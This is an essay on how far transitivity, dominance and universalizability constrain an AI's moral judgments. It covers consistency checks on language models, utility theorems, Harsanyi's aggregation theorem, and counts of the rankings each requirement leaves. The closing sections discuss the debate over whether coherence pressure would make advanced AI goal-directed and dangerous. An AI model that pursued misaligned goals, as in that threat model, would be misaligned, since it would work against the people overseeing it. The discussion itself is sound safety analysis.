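# How much transitivity, dominance and universalizability constrain an AI's value judgments

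## The three requirements and the question put to them

Transitivity, dominance and universalizability are formal requirements on value judgments. Transitivity rules out circular rankings. Dominance requires that an option be judged better overall if it is better than another in some respect and worse in none. Universalizability requires that like cases get like verdicts, whoever is involved. Philosophers and economists developed all three as conditions on what a reasonable person may think or choose. Researchers now apply them to artificial intelligence as well, because an examiner can use them to find fault with a set of answers without knowing the right answer to any question.

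Consistency checks matter most where nobody can mark the answers. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) starts from the observation that humans are poor judges of a model that outperforms them. In the paper's example, a model gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. Nobody could have marked that forecast right or wrong in 2023. But a team must survive the group stage to win the tournament, so the model must give Argentina at least a 50 percent chance of surviving it. If it gives 40 percent, at least one of the two numbers is wrong. The general method uses a relation P between questions, which a person can verify, and a relation Q that must hold between the true answers whenever P holds between the questions. The examiner looks for questions that satisfy P but whose answers from the model violate Q.

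Moral questions seem well suited to consistency checks, since raters often disagree about them and sometimes cannot follow the case. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) gave three fairly small open-weight language models several differently framed questions about the same moral scenario, each time within one school of ethics, and looked for contradictions among the answers. They did not need to decide which answers were correct. The contradiction rate ranged from negligible to 78 percent, depending on the school and the scenario. AI agents and human annotators translated the answers into formal logic before they were compared, so some of the contradictions may come from the translation. The paper lists both universalizability and a stable ordering of preferences among the things moral philosophers mean by consistency.

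### Preferences and verdicts

A preference is one agent's comparison of two things. Ana can prefer tea to coffee and Ben coffee to tea without either being mistaken. A moral verdict is a judgment that an option is better, worse, permissible or wrong, and the person making it normally means it to hold for others too. If Ana says that breaking a promise to drive someone to the hospital was worse than being late for work, and Ben denies it, most people would think that one of them is mistaken.

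The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preference as subjective, but notes that the logic of "better" does not seem to change when the word expresses an impersonal judgment. The same notation therefore works for both. A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B, A ≻ B means that A is strictly better, and A ~ B means that they are equally good.

It is less clear which of the two an examiner has collected from a language model, if either. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse. They took each answer from the probabilities the model assigned to its first word, before any reasoning, and they acknowledge that treating such a probability as a preference is an assumption.

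### Completeness and transitivity

Completeness means that for any two options A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A (both, if they tie). A diner who can compare every pair of dishes on the menu has complete preferences over the menu. Someone's preferences over disasters are incomplete if, for example, she cannot say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. She need not think the two equally bad. If she did, sparing one pyramid should make the panda's extinction the worse of the two for her, but she probably still couldn't say which was worse.

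Many philosophers doubt that reason requires completeness. Richard Jeffrey, an American philosopher of probability, proposed a weaker requirement, which most decision theorists accept. It allows a person to have gaps in her preferences as long as she could fill them without breaking any other requirement. But if a preference is only a disposition to choose, gaps are impossible for anyone who has to choose. In their experiments with AI, Wasson and colleagues told each model to respond with only 1 or 2, so the form of the question made the answers complete.

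Transitivity means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Someone who likes the train at least as much as the bus, and the bus at least as much as driving, must like the train at least as much as driving. Wasson and colleagues give the example of an AI that violates transitivity when choosing a military target. Hitting target A would make civilians watch soldiers die, hitting B would destroy an ally's tanks, and hitting C would destroy a religious site. The AI judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. It may give a decent reason for each comparison, but its judgments leave no target as the least bad.

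Other violations of transitivity seem more excusable. Suppose there are a thousand cups of coffee, where the first has no sugar and each later cup has one more grain than the one before. Nobody can taste the difference between neighboring cups, so a drinker who dislikes sugar may rank each cup equal to the next and yet strictly prefer the first to the last. Philosophers also disagree about whether transitivity holds at all. Larry Temkin has argued that different considerations can matter in different comparisons. For example, speed might decide between cars A and B, safety between B and C, and beauty between A and C. John Broome replies that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better", because how good a fully described car is cannot depend on which car it is compared with.

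### Three uses of "dominance"

An option dominates another if it is better in at least one respect and worse in none. If two building designs match in cost, looks and sustainability, the one with better fire safety dominates. Whether one option dominates another depends on which respects are compared, and writers use "dominance" for three quite different choices of respects.

In ethics and economics, each respect is usually one person's well-being. A change that is better for someone and worse for no one is therefore an improvement, and economists call an outcome Pareto efficient when no such change is possible. Though it looks almost undeniable, this principle assumes that nothing matters beyond each person's well-being. A convinced egalitarian might object to a gain that goes entirely to the richest man in town. Applying the principle when different people exist in each outcome also requires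 deciding whether someone can be worse off for never having existed.

In decision theory, the respects that dominance compares are the possible states of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example with three options for a walk. With an umbrella, the walk is comfortable in rain or shine. Without one, it is very comfortable if dry and miserable if wet. A third, bizarre option makes the walk wet and miserable whatever the weather. Taking the umbrella is better than the bizarre option in every state, so a walker can reject the bizarre option without knowing the chance of rain, provided that carrying an umbrella does not affect the weather. Neither taking the umbrella nor leaving it at home dominates the other, so the walker needs probabilities to choose between them.

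When choices come in sequence, dominance is a relation between strategies, or whole plans of action. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is sure to leave the agent better off by its own standards. This sense of dominance underlies the claim, set out in AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), that an agent with circular preferences will give up things it values for nothing.

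Dominance and transitivity can also conflict. A shopper compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1's red ball to box 2's, box 2's green ball to box 3's, and box 3's blue ball to box 1's. In each comparison, she is indifferent between the two boxes' other balls. Dominance, applied color by color, then ranks box 1 above box 2, box 2 above box 3, and box 3 above box 1. Her ranking of red balls was already intransitive, much like the coffee drinker's, because she prefers box 1's to box 2's yet ranks both equal to box 3's. If her ranking within each color were complete and transitive, dominance could not produce a cycle.

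### Universalizability

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare (1919–2002) gave universalizability its modern form. It requires the same verdict on cases that are alike in their general features, and whether a case involves you or me is not a general feature. If it would be bad of you to lie to me, then it would be bad of me to lie to you, unless I can point to a difference between the two lies other than who we are.

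Hare distinguished a principle's universality from its breadth, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* recounts. "Always give true evidence on oath" is universal because it names nobody, even though it covers few situations. "Everyone must tell Socrates the truth" applies to the whole human race but is not universal, because it singles out an individual.

How much universalizability excludes depends on which features a judge may cite. No two real situations match in every general feature, and a judge who wants to excuse himself can usually find a difference, such as the other man being left-handed. Universalizability alone does not show that left-handedness is irrelevant, so Hare also relied on an argument about what a person could sincerely prescribe if he had to occupy the other position.

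Universalizability is also weaker than impartiality, which requires that an outcome stay exactly as good when people swap shares. The rule "It is better when the taller person gets more" names no one and is universalizable. But it is not impartial, because under it the outcome gets worse if a taller person with a larger share swaps with a shorter person.

### From rankings to numbers

A utility function u assigns a number to each option so that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. By the ordinal representation theorem, such a function exists for a finite set of options if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive.

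The relation "at least as large as" is complete and transitive on numbers, so any ranking that matches them is too. For the converse, let u(A) be the number of options, including A, that A is at least as good as.

- Suppose A ≽ B. By transitivity, A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as. So A's count is no smaller than B's, and u(A) ≥ u(B).
- Suppose instead that A ≽ B fails. By completeness B ≽ A, so by the same reasoning B's count includes everything in A's. It also includes B itself, which A's does not. So u(B) > u(A).

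The two cases together give the required match. For someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday destination, the scores are 3, 2 and 1. If we score the three military targets by "at least as wrong as", each gets 2, counting itself and one other. The equal scores reveal the circle, because every verdict was strict. Wasson and colleagues use nearly the same count to order moral principles, after checking that a set of answers contains no circle. It matters that the set is finite. Gerard Debreu showed in 1954 that a person who ranks bundles by one continuous quantity and uses a second only to break ties has a complete and transitive ranking that no utility function fits.

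These scores represent only the order of the options. Suppose one pair of options has ordinal utilities 2 and 4, and another has 0 and 5. A coin toss between the first pair averages 3, and one between the second pair averages 2.5. But replacing the 5 with 10 preserves the order and raises the second average to 5, which reverses the comparison. Weighing risks therefore requires scores that represent more than order.

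John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern obtained such numbers in 1944 by asking about lotteries. If a traveler is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Their theorem gives the conditions under which this always works. Write pA + (1−p)B for a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise; A and B may themselves be lotteries, and only the final chances matter. The four axioms are:

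1. Completeness, over all lotteries.
2. Transitivity, over all lotteries.
3. Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which pA + (1−p)C ~ B.
4. Independence: for any C and any p above zero, A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C.

With finitely many basic outcomes, a ranking of lotteries satisfies all four conditions if and only if there is a function u on the outcomes such that the better lottery always has the higher expected utility, which is the average of u weighted by the probabilities.

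Continuity can sound monstrous, since it implies that some tiny risk of death is worth taking for ten dollars. But people do cross the street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence has had the rougher history. The economist Maurice Allais devised choices like these in the early 1950s, with one winning ticket out of a hundred:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
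| Lottery 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Lottery 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer lottery 2 to lottery 1 and lottery 3 to lottery 4. Within each pair, the last column is the same for both lotteries, and without that column the two choices are identical. These preferences violate independence, and no utility function fits them. Many people who see this still don't want to change their minds.

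The traveler's utilities for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could be 0, 3/4 and 1, or equally well 1, 4 and 5, because any rescaling u′ = au + b with a above zero represents the same preferences. So it makes no sense to call Bangkok three quarters as good as Cardiff, since on the second scale the fraction is four fifths. Ratios of differences do stay the same: on both scales the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. Utilities also can't be compared between people. Two travelers can share every preference over every lottery even if one loves Cardiff and the other only dislikes it least, so adding utilities across people requires a further assumption. The axioms also put no limit on what a person may want. A sadist can satisfy all four, and so can any behavior if outcomes are described finely enough.

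### Breach and pass

Each of these requirements raises two questions about an AI's value judgments that need separate answers. The first is whether violating the requirement shows an error, and the second is whether satisfying it shows that the judgments are correct.

In the World Cup example, a breach shows an error because the rule linking the two forecasts is a matter of logic and nobody disputes how the events relate. A breach is less conclusive for value judgments. Someone who follows Temkin can deny that the circular ranking of military targets is a mistake, and a judge whose verdict changes with the names may say that the cases differed in some other way. In these cases, a breach shows only that either at least one verdict is mistaken or the requirement does not apply as the examiner supposed.

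An examiner who is sure of the requirement still does not learn from a violation which verdict to give up. Reversing any one of the three verdicts about the targets restores a consistent ranking, but each reversal makes a different target the least bad, so the violation does not help decide among them. Reversing "C is worse than A" makes C the least bad, reversing "A is worse than B" makes A the least bad, and reversing "B is worse than C" makes B the least bad.

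Passing establishes even less. Fluri and colleagues point out that a single counterexample proves inconsistency, while proving consistency over all inputs is hard for most properties. Even an AI that passed on every case could still have wrong values. Reversing a complete and transitive ranking produces another complete and transitive ranking. Unless everything ties, at least one of the two is wrong, and an examiner cannot use transitivity to find out which. A judge who approved of cruelty equally for everyone would satisfy universalizability. Dominance does fix the direction of a ranking, but only between options where one is in no respect worse than the other, which is rarely true in hard moral cases.

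De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Google model to produce moral arguments that the model itself rated highly. After training, its verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas changed with the order of the options in 6.6 percent of pairs, down from 14.3 percent. But its accuracy at picking the right moral for a fable, a task with reference answers, fell from 56.5 to 53.4 percent.

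## How many rankings of nine outcomes each requirement leaves

Suppose two people, Ann and Bob, each have a welfare level of 0, 1 or 2, and a higher level is better for the person who has it. The outcome (0,2) gives Ann 0 and Bob 2. There are nine possible outcomes, which form 36 pairs. A judge picks the better outcome in every pair and never calls a tie. Each pair allows two answers, so there are 2^36, or about 68.7 billion, possible sets of verdicts.

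### From 68.7 billion to three

Transitivity leaves only the sets of verdicts that rank all nine outcomes from best to worst. Any of the nine outcomes could come first, any of the remaining eight could come second, and so on, which makes 9! = 362,880 rankings, or about one in 189,000 of the possible sets of verdicts. Some of these rankings are very strange, such as one with (0,0) at the top and (2,2) at the bottom.

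To apply dominance, let the two numbers in each outcome be Ann's welfare and Bob's welfare. Dominance then requires that (1,2) be better than (0,2), because it is better for Ann and no worse for Bob. Dominance fixes 27 of the 36 verdicts. In the other nine pairs, one outcome is better for Ann and the other is better for Bob, so dominance alone leaves 2^9 = 512 sets of verdicts, far fewer than transitivity alone leaves. Some of the 512 are circular. For example, a judge could say that (0,2) is better than (0,1), as dominance requires, that (0,1) is better than (1,0), and that (1,0) is better than (0,2). Transitivity removes the circular sets and leaves 42 rankings.

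One of the 42 rankings orders outcomes by Ann's welfare and uses Bob's only to break ties. Impartiality excludes all 42 because they have no ties, and an impartial judge must rank (0,1) and (1,0) equally. Of the nine comparisons that dominance left open, three are between an outcome and its mirror image, so these become ties. The requirements together settle four more. For instance, (0,2) is exactly as good as (2,0), and (2,0) dominates (1,0), so by transitivity (0,2) is better than (1,0). The two still open compare (1,1) with (0,2) and with (2,0), and impartiality requires the same verdict on both.

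The nine outcomes thus fall into six classes, one for each pair of welfare levels regardless of who has which. The two worst are (0,0) and then (0,1), and the two best are (1,2) and then (2,2). Only the order of (1,1) and (0,2) remains open. This leaves two strict rankings, with either (1,1) or (0,2) higher, and a third in which they tie.

Total welfare and equality give different answers to this last question. Someone who ranks outcomes by total welfare calls (1,1) and (0,2) equally good, since both add up to 2. Someone who values equality, or gives extra weight to the worse off, ranks (1,1) higher. Someone who cares most about how well the best-off person does ranks (0,2) higher, but this view has far fewer defenders. If we add a welfare level of 3, the first two views conflict directly, because (0,3) has a larger total than (1,1) but leaves one person at 0.

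### Finer scales

The number of remaining rankings grows quickly as the scale gets finer. The table counts strict rankings of the classes, so it already accounts for the ties that impartiality requires.

| Welfare levels | Classes | Strict rankings of the classes | Rankings that respect dominance | Share that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 720 | 2 | 1 in 360 |
| 4 | 10 | 3,628,800 | 12 | 1 in 302,400 |
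| 5 | 15 | 1.3 trillion | 286 | 1 in 4.6 billion |
| 6 | 21 | 51 quintillion | 33,592 | 1 in 1.5 quadrillion |

As welfare levels are added, the share of rankings ruled out approaches one, but the number left keeps growing, reaching 23,178,480 with seven levels. These counts can be calculated from the definitions without observing a judge. The Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists them under the title *Strict sense ballot numbers*. The sequence also counts the ways to fill a triangle with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on so that they increase along every row and column. Our classes form such a triangle, with the lower welfare level giving the row and the higher one the column. For n levels, the formula is (n(n+1)/2)! multiplied by (i−1)!/(2i−1)! for each i from 1 to n. For three levels, that is 720 × 1 × 1/6 × 1/60 = 2.

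With four levels, five comparisons are open: (1,1) against (0,2), (1,1) against (0,3), (1,2) against (0,3), (2,2) against (0,3), and (2,2) against (1,3). Each compares a more equal outcome with a less equal one. The new rankings come from different views on how much total welfare is worth giving up for a given gain in equality.

A further requirement can settle all these comparisons, but only by assuming an answer to the moral question. For example, suppose that moving one unit of welfare from one person to another never makes an outcome better or worse. Then (0,3) ties with (1,2), (0,2) ties with (1,1), and only total welfare matters.

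The economist Amartya Sen examined a requirement that points the other way in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics* (1976). If Ann is worse off than Bob in both of two outcomes, and one outcome is better for Ann while the other is better for Bob, then the one that is better for Ann must be at least as good. On a longer scale, this requirement makes (1,2) at least as good as (0,9). Since (3,3) dominates (1,2), it is better than (0,9), and it would still be better if the 9 were 9,000. Sen proved that, for two people, this requirement together with dominance, impartiality and two background conditions leaves only one rule, which compares the worse-off person in each outcome first and the better-off person only if the worse-off are level. Sen had doubts about extending the rule beyond two people, because in a population of a billion it can favor one person against the interests of everybody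 else.

Both requirements go beyond consistency. Sen's *Rawls versus Bentham* compares the utilitarian rule with John Rawls's rule of maximizing the welfare of the worst off. Sen concludes that both omit something essential, because the utilitarian rule ignores how well off people are and Rawls's rule ignores how much they gain or lose.

### The share of answers a test permits

Economists have a standard way of measuring how strict a requirement is. A theory that permits a wide range of behavior fits the data easily, so a good fit should count only in proportion to what the theory rules out. Reinhard Selten proposed the formula m = r − a, which he analyzed in *Properties of a Measure of Predictive Success* (1991). Here r is the share of observations that fit the theory, and a is the share of all possible outcomes that the theory permits. A theory that permits everything has r = 1 and a =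 1, so it scores zero.

Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, applied this measure to tests of whether shoppers' purchases fit a single stable set of preferences. A household may pass such a test because its preferences are consistent or because it never had a chance to fail. Suppose a household spends all its income, which rises so much faster than prices that each year it could buy any basket it could have bought the year before and still have money left. It cannot fail the test, because it never chooses a basket it could have afforded in an earlier year. Using a large survey that followed Spanish consumers over time, Beatty and Crawford found that accounting for the strictness of the test can radically change how well the economic theory appears to perform.

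By this measure the nine-outcome tests do very well. A judge whose verdicts are transitive scores about 0.999995, and one who also respects dominance scores almost exactly 1. A judge who answered by tossing a coin would pass the transitivity test about once in 189,000 attempts, so a pass is good evidence that the answers were not random. But the value of a depends on treating all 68.7 billion sets of verdicts as equally serious possibilities, and most of them have no supporters. The rival moral theories are all among the few sets that pass, and there the measure barely distinguishes a test that leaves 362,880 rankings from one that leaves 42.

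### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The strongest claim that coherence fixes a moral theory comes from the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Utilitarians had long held that the goodness of an outcome is the sum of everyone's well-being, but had said little about why well-being should be added up. Harsanyi derived a sum from premises that do not mention addition. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, consider this perhaps the most important contribution to ethical theory in the last century.

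The theorem concerns lotteries over outcomes. In the version that Greaves (2017) sets out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, it has three premises:

1. The ranking of lotteries as better or worse overall satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
2. For each person, the ranking of lotteries as better or worse for that person satisfies them too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

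The third premise is dominance among people, applied to lotteries. Economists call it the ex ante Pareto principle because it concerns people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Together, the premises imply that each person can be given a utility function u_i such that one lottery is better overall than another exactly when its expected sum of these utilities is higher.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove this with an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so let a banana have utility 1 and a coconut utility 0 for each of them. Suppose an apple has utility 0.6 for Ann and a strawberry has utility 0.8 for Bob. Let x be how good it is overall if Ann gets the apple and Bob gets the strawberry, on a moral scale from 0, where both get coconuts, to 1, where both get bananas.

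- Compare two lotteries. In the first, a coin toss decides whether Ann and Bob both get their fruit or both get coconuts. In the second, the toss decides which of them gets their fruit while the other gets a coconut. Either way, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The lotteries are equally good for each of them, so by the third premise they are equally good overall.
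- Now consider the outcome where Ann gets the apple and Bob a coconut. For Ann, the apple is exactly as good as a 0.6 chance of a banana and a 0.4 chance of a coconut. Bob gets a coconut in any case. So the outcome is as good overall as a 0.6 chance of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, with two coconuts otherwise. If w is the moral value of a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, this lottery is worth 0.6w.
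- In the same way, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob is worth 0.8v, where v is the moral value of a coconut for Ann and a banana for Bob.
- The first lottery is worth 0.5x, and the second is worth 0.5(0.6w) + 0.5(0.8v). They are equally good, so x = 0.6w + 0.8v.

The moral value is a weighted sum of Ann's utility and Bob's. The proof assumes that the fruits can go to the two people in any combination. *Measure of Morality* (2025) states a similar assumption as a separate condition, that some possible state exists for every combination of individual utilities.

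The weights have no moral meaning yet, because any utility scale can be stretched. We can always choose units for Ann's and Bob's utilities that make both weights equal to 1, but this does not show that the judge cares equally about them. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the same point about a version of the theorem for very large populations, which guarantees equal weights only if the utility scale is meaningful in itself.

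Impartiality supplies the missing step if welfare levels are comparable between people. If (w,v) and (v,w) are equally good for any two levels w and v, then u_Ann(w) + u_Bob(v) = u_Ann(v) + u_Bob(w), so the gap between Bob's utility and Ann's is the same at every level. This gap cancels in every comparison, so one utility function u works for both.

### What the utility numbers measure

Harsanyi's theorem does not settle the comparison between (1,1) and (0,2). Set u(0) = 0 and u(2) = 1, and let u(1) be some number m between 0 and 1. Then (0,2) is worth 1 and (1,1) is worth 2m, so (1,1) is better if m is above one half, (0,2) is better if m is below one half, and they tie if m is one half. All three rankings left by the earlier requirements therefore satisfy Harsanyi's premises too.

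On the four-level scale, the theorem excludes two of the 12 rankings. One of them puts (1,1) above (0,2), (2,2) above (1,3), and (0,3) above (1,2). Set u(0) = 0, u(1) = a, u(2) = b and u(3) = 1. The first comparison requires 2a > b. The second and third require 2b > 1 + a and 1 > a + b, which together give b > 2a and contradict the first. The ranking that reverses all three comparisons is excluded in the same way. The other ten each fit some choice of a and b. They include the ranking that always puts the worse-off person first, which fits a = 0.6 and b = 0.9.

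Attitude to risk determines m. By construction, m is above one half exactly when a certain welfare level of 1 is better for a person than an even chance of 0 or 2. Harsanyi's premises therefore imply that if we should be cautious with one person's welfare, we should also favor the worse off when welfare is unequal between people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with a utility equal to the square root of welfare. Two people at 5 each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one at 10 and one at 0 have about 3.2, although total welfare is the same.

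Sen had raised this as an objection to Harsanyi in 1976. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities represent how someone ranks lotteries, and they need not be proportional to welfare. In an imaginary conversation Sen wrote to show this, one speaker says that two people have welfare 2 and 5 in outcome x, and 0 and 10 in outcome y. The speaker recommends x, although total welfare is higher in y. He also obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the utilities that represent his choices are 4 and 7 in x, and 0 and 10 in y. These add up to 11 in x and 10 in y, so he maximizes a sum of utilities, as Harsanyi's theorem requires, but does not maximize total welfare.

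The economist John Weymark later formalized the objection, and it has become the dominant reading of the theorem. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept that Harsanyi needs an extra premise to reach utilitarianism. The usual candidate, which the philosopher John Broome named Bernoulli's hypothesis, is that a lottery is better for someone exactly when it gives them more expected welfare. The hypothesis makes u(1) one half and the tie between (1,1) and (0,2) correct. It also implies that an even chance of doubling your welfare or losing all of it is just as good for you as keeping what you have, which few people believe at first.

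Greaves defends Harsanyi differently, arguing that the early utilitarians never defined "well-being" precisely enough for anyone to say whether utility measures it correctly. Warehouse workers might be able to tell which of two boxes is bigger by seeing which one fits through a door, but have no answer to whether one is twice the size of the other, since that could mean twice the height or twice the volume. Similarly, we may know that Bob is better off at 2 than at 1 without knowing whether that step is as large as the step from 0 to 1. On this view, Harsanyi was free to use lotteries to define the size of the steps, and his dispute with Sen is mostly verbal. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, acknowledged that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse had identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he still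 didn't think their proposal rescued the case for utilitarianism.

Greaves may well be right about the word, but this does not help a judge choose between (1,1) and (0,2). If utility defines welfare and m is 0.7, the middle level is 0.7 of the way up and the total favors (1,1). If m is 0.3, the total favors (0,2). The judge counts as a utilitarian in both cases. The theorem guarantees that there is a sum, but the verdict depends on m, which none of the premises fixes.

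### What the example assumed from the start

The requirements rule out as many rankings as they do because the setup includes two moral assumptions. The first, which comes from dominance, is that a gain in anyone's welfare counts in favor of an outcome. Harsanyi's original 1955 premise was weaker than the third premise above. It required only that two lotteries be equally good overall if they are equally good for each person. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that this yields a weighted sum whose weights need not be positive, so a judge could satisfy it while counting every gain in Ann's welfare as a loss. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a judge who violates the Pareto principle only slightly will still have a rule close to a weighted sum.

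The second assumption is that only each person's welfare counts. The notation (0,2) leaves out everything else, including how the outcome came about. If the judge could consider other facts, there would be more outcomes to rank and the tests would be easier to pass. The notation also covers only two people, so it can't represent whether a third person should exist.

Lotteries make the assumption easier to see. Suppose one coin toss gives Ann and Bob either 2 each or 0 each, and another gives 2 to one of them and 0 to the other. Each person has an even chance of 2 in both lotteries, so by the third premise the lotteries are equally good. This is the first step of the proof with the fruit. An egalitarian can consistently reject this step, because the first lottery is sure to leave Ann and Bob equal, the second is sure to leave them unequal, and she thinks equality has value beyond what it does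 for each person.

The economist Peter Diamond raised a related objection in 1967. Impartiality makes (2,0) and (0,2) equally good. The independence axiom then implies that tossing a coin between them is no better than giving the 2 to Ann. Most people think the coin toss is fairer. Harsanyi replied that people who act on behalf of society should meet higher standards of rationality than they do in private life. Sen answered that this does not settle whether ignoring the fairness of the procedure is a higher standard.

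Sen also pointed out that utilitarianism and its egalitarian rivals both ignore desert. Many people would prefer (0,2) to (1,1) if Bob has 2 because he did a hard job that Ann turned down, but hardly anyone would if he has 2 because he robbed her. A judge who sees only the welfare levels has to give the same verdict in both cases.

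## How redescribing outcomes makes any choices coherent

Transitivity allowed the judge of Ann and Bob only 362,880 of 68.7 billion sets of verdicts because (0,2) counted as the same outcome in every comparison. Suppose the judge instead treats "(0,2) when the alternative is (1,1)" and "(0,2) when the alternative is (1,0)" as different outcomes, and splits every other outcome the same way. Each of the nine outcomes then becomes eight, one for each alternative, for a total of 72. Each of these appears in only one of the 36 comparisons. Verdicts can run in a circle only if each outcome in the circle appears in two comparisons, so transitivity now permits all 68.7 billion sets. Dominance also stops ruling out any verdicts if the judge may treat the alternative as one more respect in which an outcome can be better or worse. Philosophers call this splitting of outcomes redescription, or reindividuation.

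### The twitching robot

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used redescription to attack a popular argument about advanced AI. The argument starts from the claim that an agent whose choices fit no utility function will lose things it values. A very intelligent system would avoid such losses, so it would maximize expected utility. It would therefore pursue goals, which would make it dangerous if its goals differed from ours. Shah objected to the step from maximizing expected utility to pursuing goals, because a robot that only twitches on the floor also maximizes expected utility for some utility function.

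*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes a utility function that makes the robot's choices coherent, whatever they are. A history is a complete record of what the robot observes and does. The function assigns 1 to every history in which the robot always does what it actually does in each situation, and 0 to every other history.

Whatever happens around the robot, its actual way of behaving produces a history worth 1, so its expected utility is 1, the highest possible. Any other way of behaving has some chance of producing a history worth 0, so its expected utility is lower. Ranking lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, whatever the utility function, so the robot cannot violate any of them. This reasoning doesn't depend on the twitching, and it applies equally to a chess program, a bottle cap, and a shopper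 who keeps paying to swap the same three things in a circle.

If the battery of Shah's robot runs out, the history is still worth 1, because lying still is what the robot in fact does in that situation. The function therefore does not describe a robot that wants to twitch. A robot that wanted to twitch for as long as possible would have a reason to guard its power supply, and Shah agrees that such a robot could be dangerous, as Ronny Fernandez notes in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*.

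Redescription is sometimes legitimate. Grace mentions a traveler who pays to fly to Paris and later pays to fly home. If the outcomes are places, she preferred Paris to home and then home to Paris, and the airline has money-pumped her. If the outcomes are histories, she wanted a few days in Paris followed by a return home, as most tourists do. Under a rule against all redescription, her choices would count as incoherent, like the shopper's.

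### Coherence on the inside

Grace accepts that any behavior could be coherent, but thinks Shah's argument proves less than people take it to prove. Coherence matters if it makes some behaviors less likely than others, even if it rules none out. A utility function that fits the twitching shows only that the probability of twitching isn't zero.

Her other reply is that looking coherent differs from being coherent. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happily talking. In the other car, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. Both cars are standing still, but we expect the second one to drive off eventually.

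Grace makes the same point with an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and can't attend the classes that justified the upgrade. An observer can invent a utility function that fits these purchases, such as one that values agreeing with salespeople. But if the program actually wants its owner to have a good membership and to have money, and weighs the two differently from one offer to the next, it is defeating its own aims and has a reason to change.

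Grace thinks such changes would usually make a system more goal-directed. A creature that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting the exact sequence of its past trades, or something unrelated. Settling on twelve also stops it from wasting balls, so it gets more of what it wanted.

She doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still choose inconsistently in Allais's lotteries. According to AI Impacts, the pressure changes a system only if the system detects the inconsistency, the likely losses are large enough to deserve attention, the prospect of loss motivates it to become consistent, and it can alter its own preferences. Someone with power over the system, such as its maker, could make it consistent instead.

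Grace's argument is weakest where it relies on a system having real preferences beyond its behavior. We could ask the couples in the cars what they prefer, but it is harder to say what would settle the question for a program. Grace admits in a footnote that she isn't sure when an inner mechanism counts as a preference. She suggests that it depends on whether the mechanism tends to produce actions that favor certain outcomes over a range of circumstances. This is again partly a test of behavior, and an examiner can apply it only after deciding which circumstances contain the same outcome.

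### Scoring states instead of histories

Shah's construction works because the utility function can depend on the whole history. A natural remedy is to let it depend only on the state of the world at a given time. If utility also rises with money, this rules out the shopper who pays to go in a circle, because she ends with the same goods and less money, and so with lower utility.

The restriction also rules out reasonable concerns. Whether Bob has 2 because he did a hard job or because he robbed Ann is a fact about the past, as is whether someone kept a promise. The tourist's concern is ruled out too, unless the state of the world includes her memories of Paris. But if states include memories, photographs and bank records, then different histories nearly always lead to different states, and the restriction excludes very little. It excludes what its supporters want only if states are described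 coarsely, and somebody has to choose which details to leave out.

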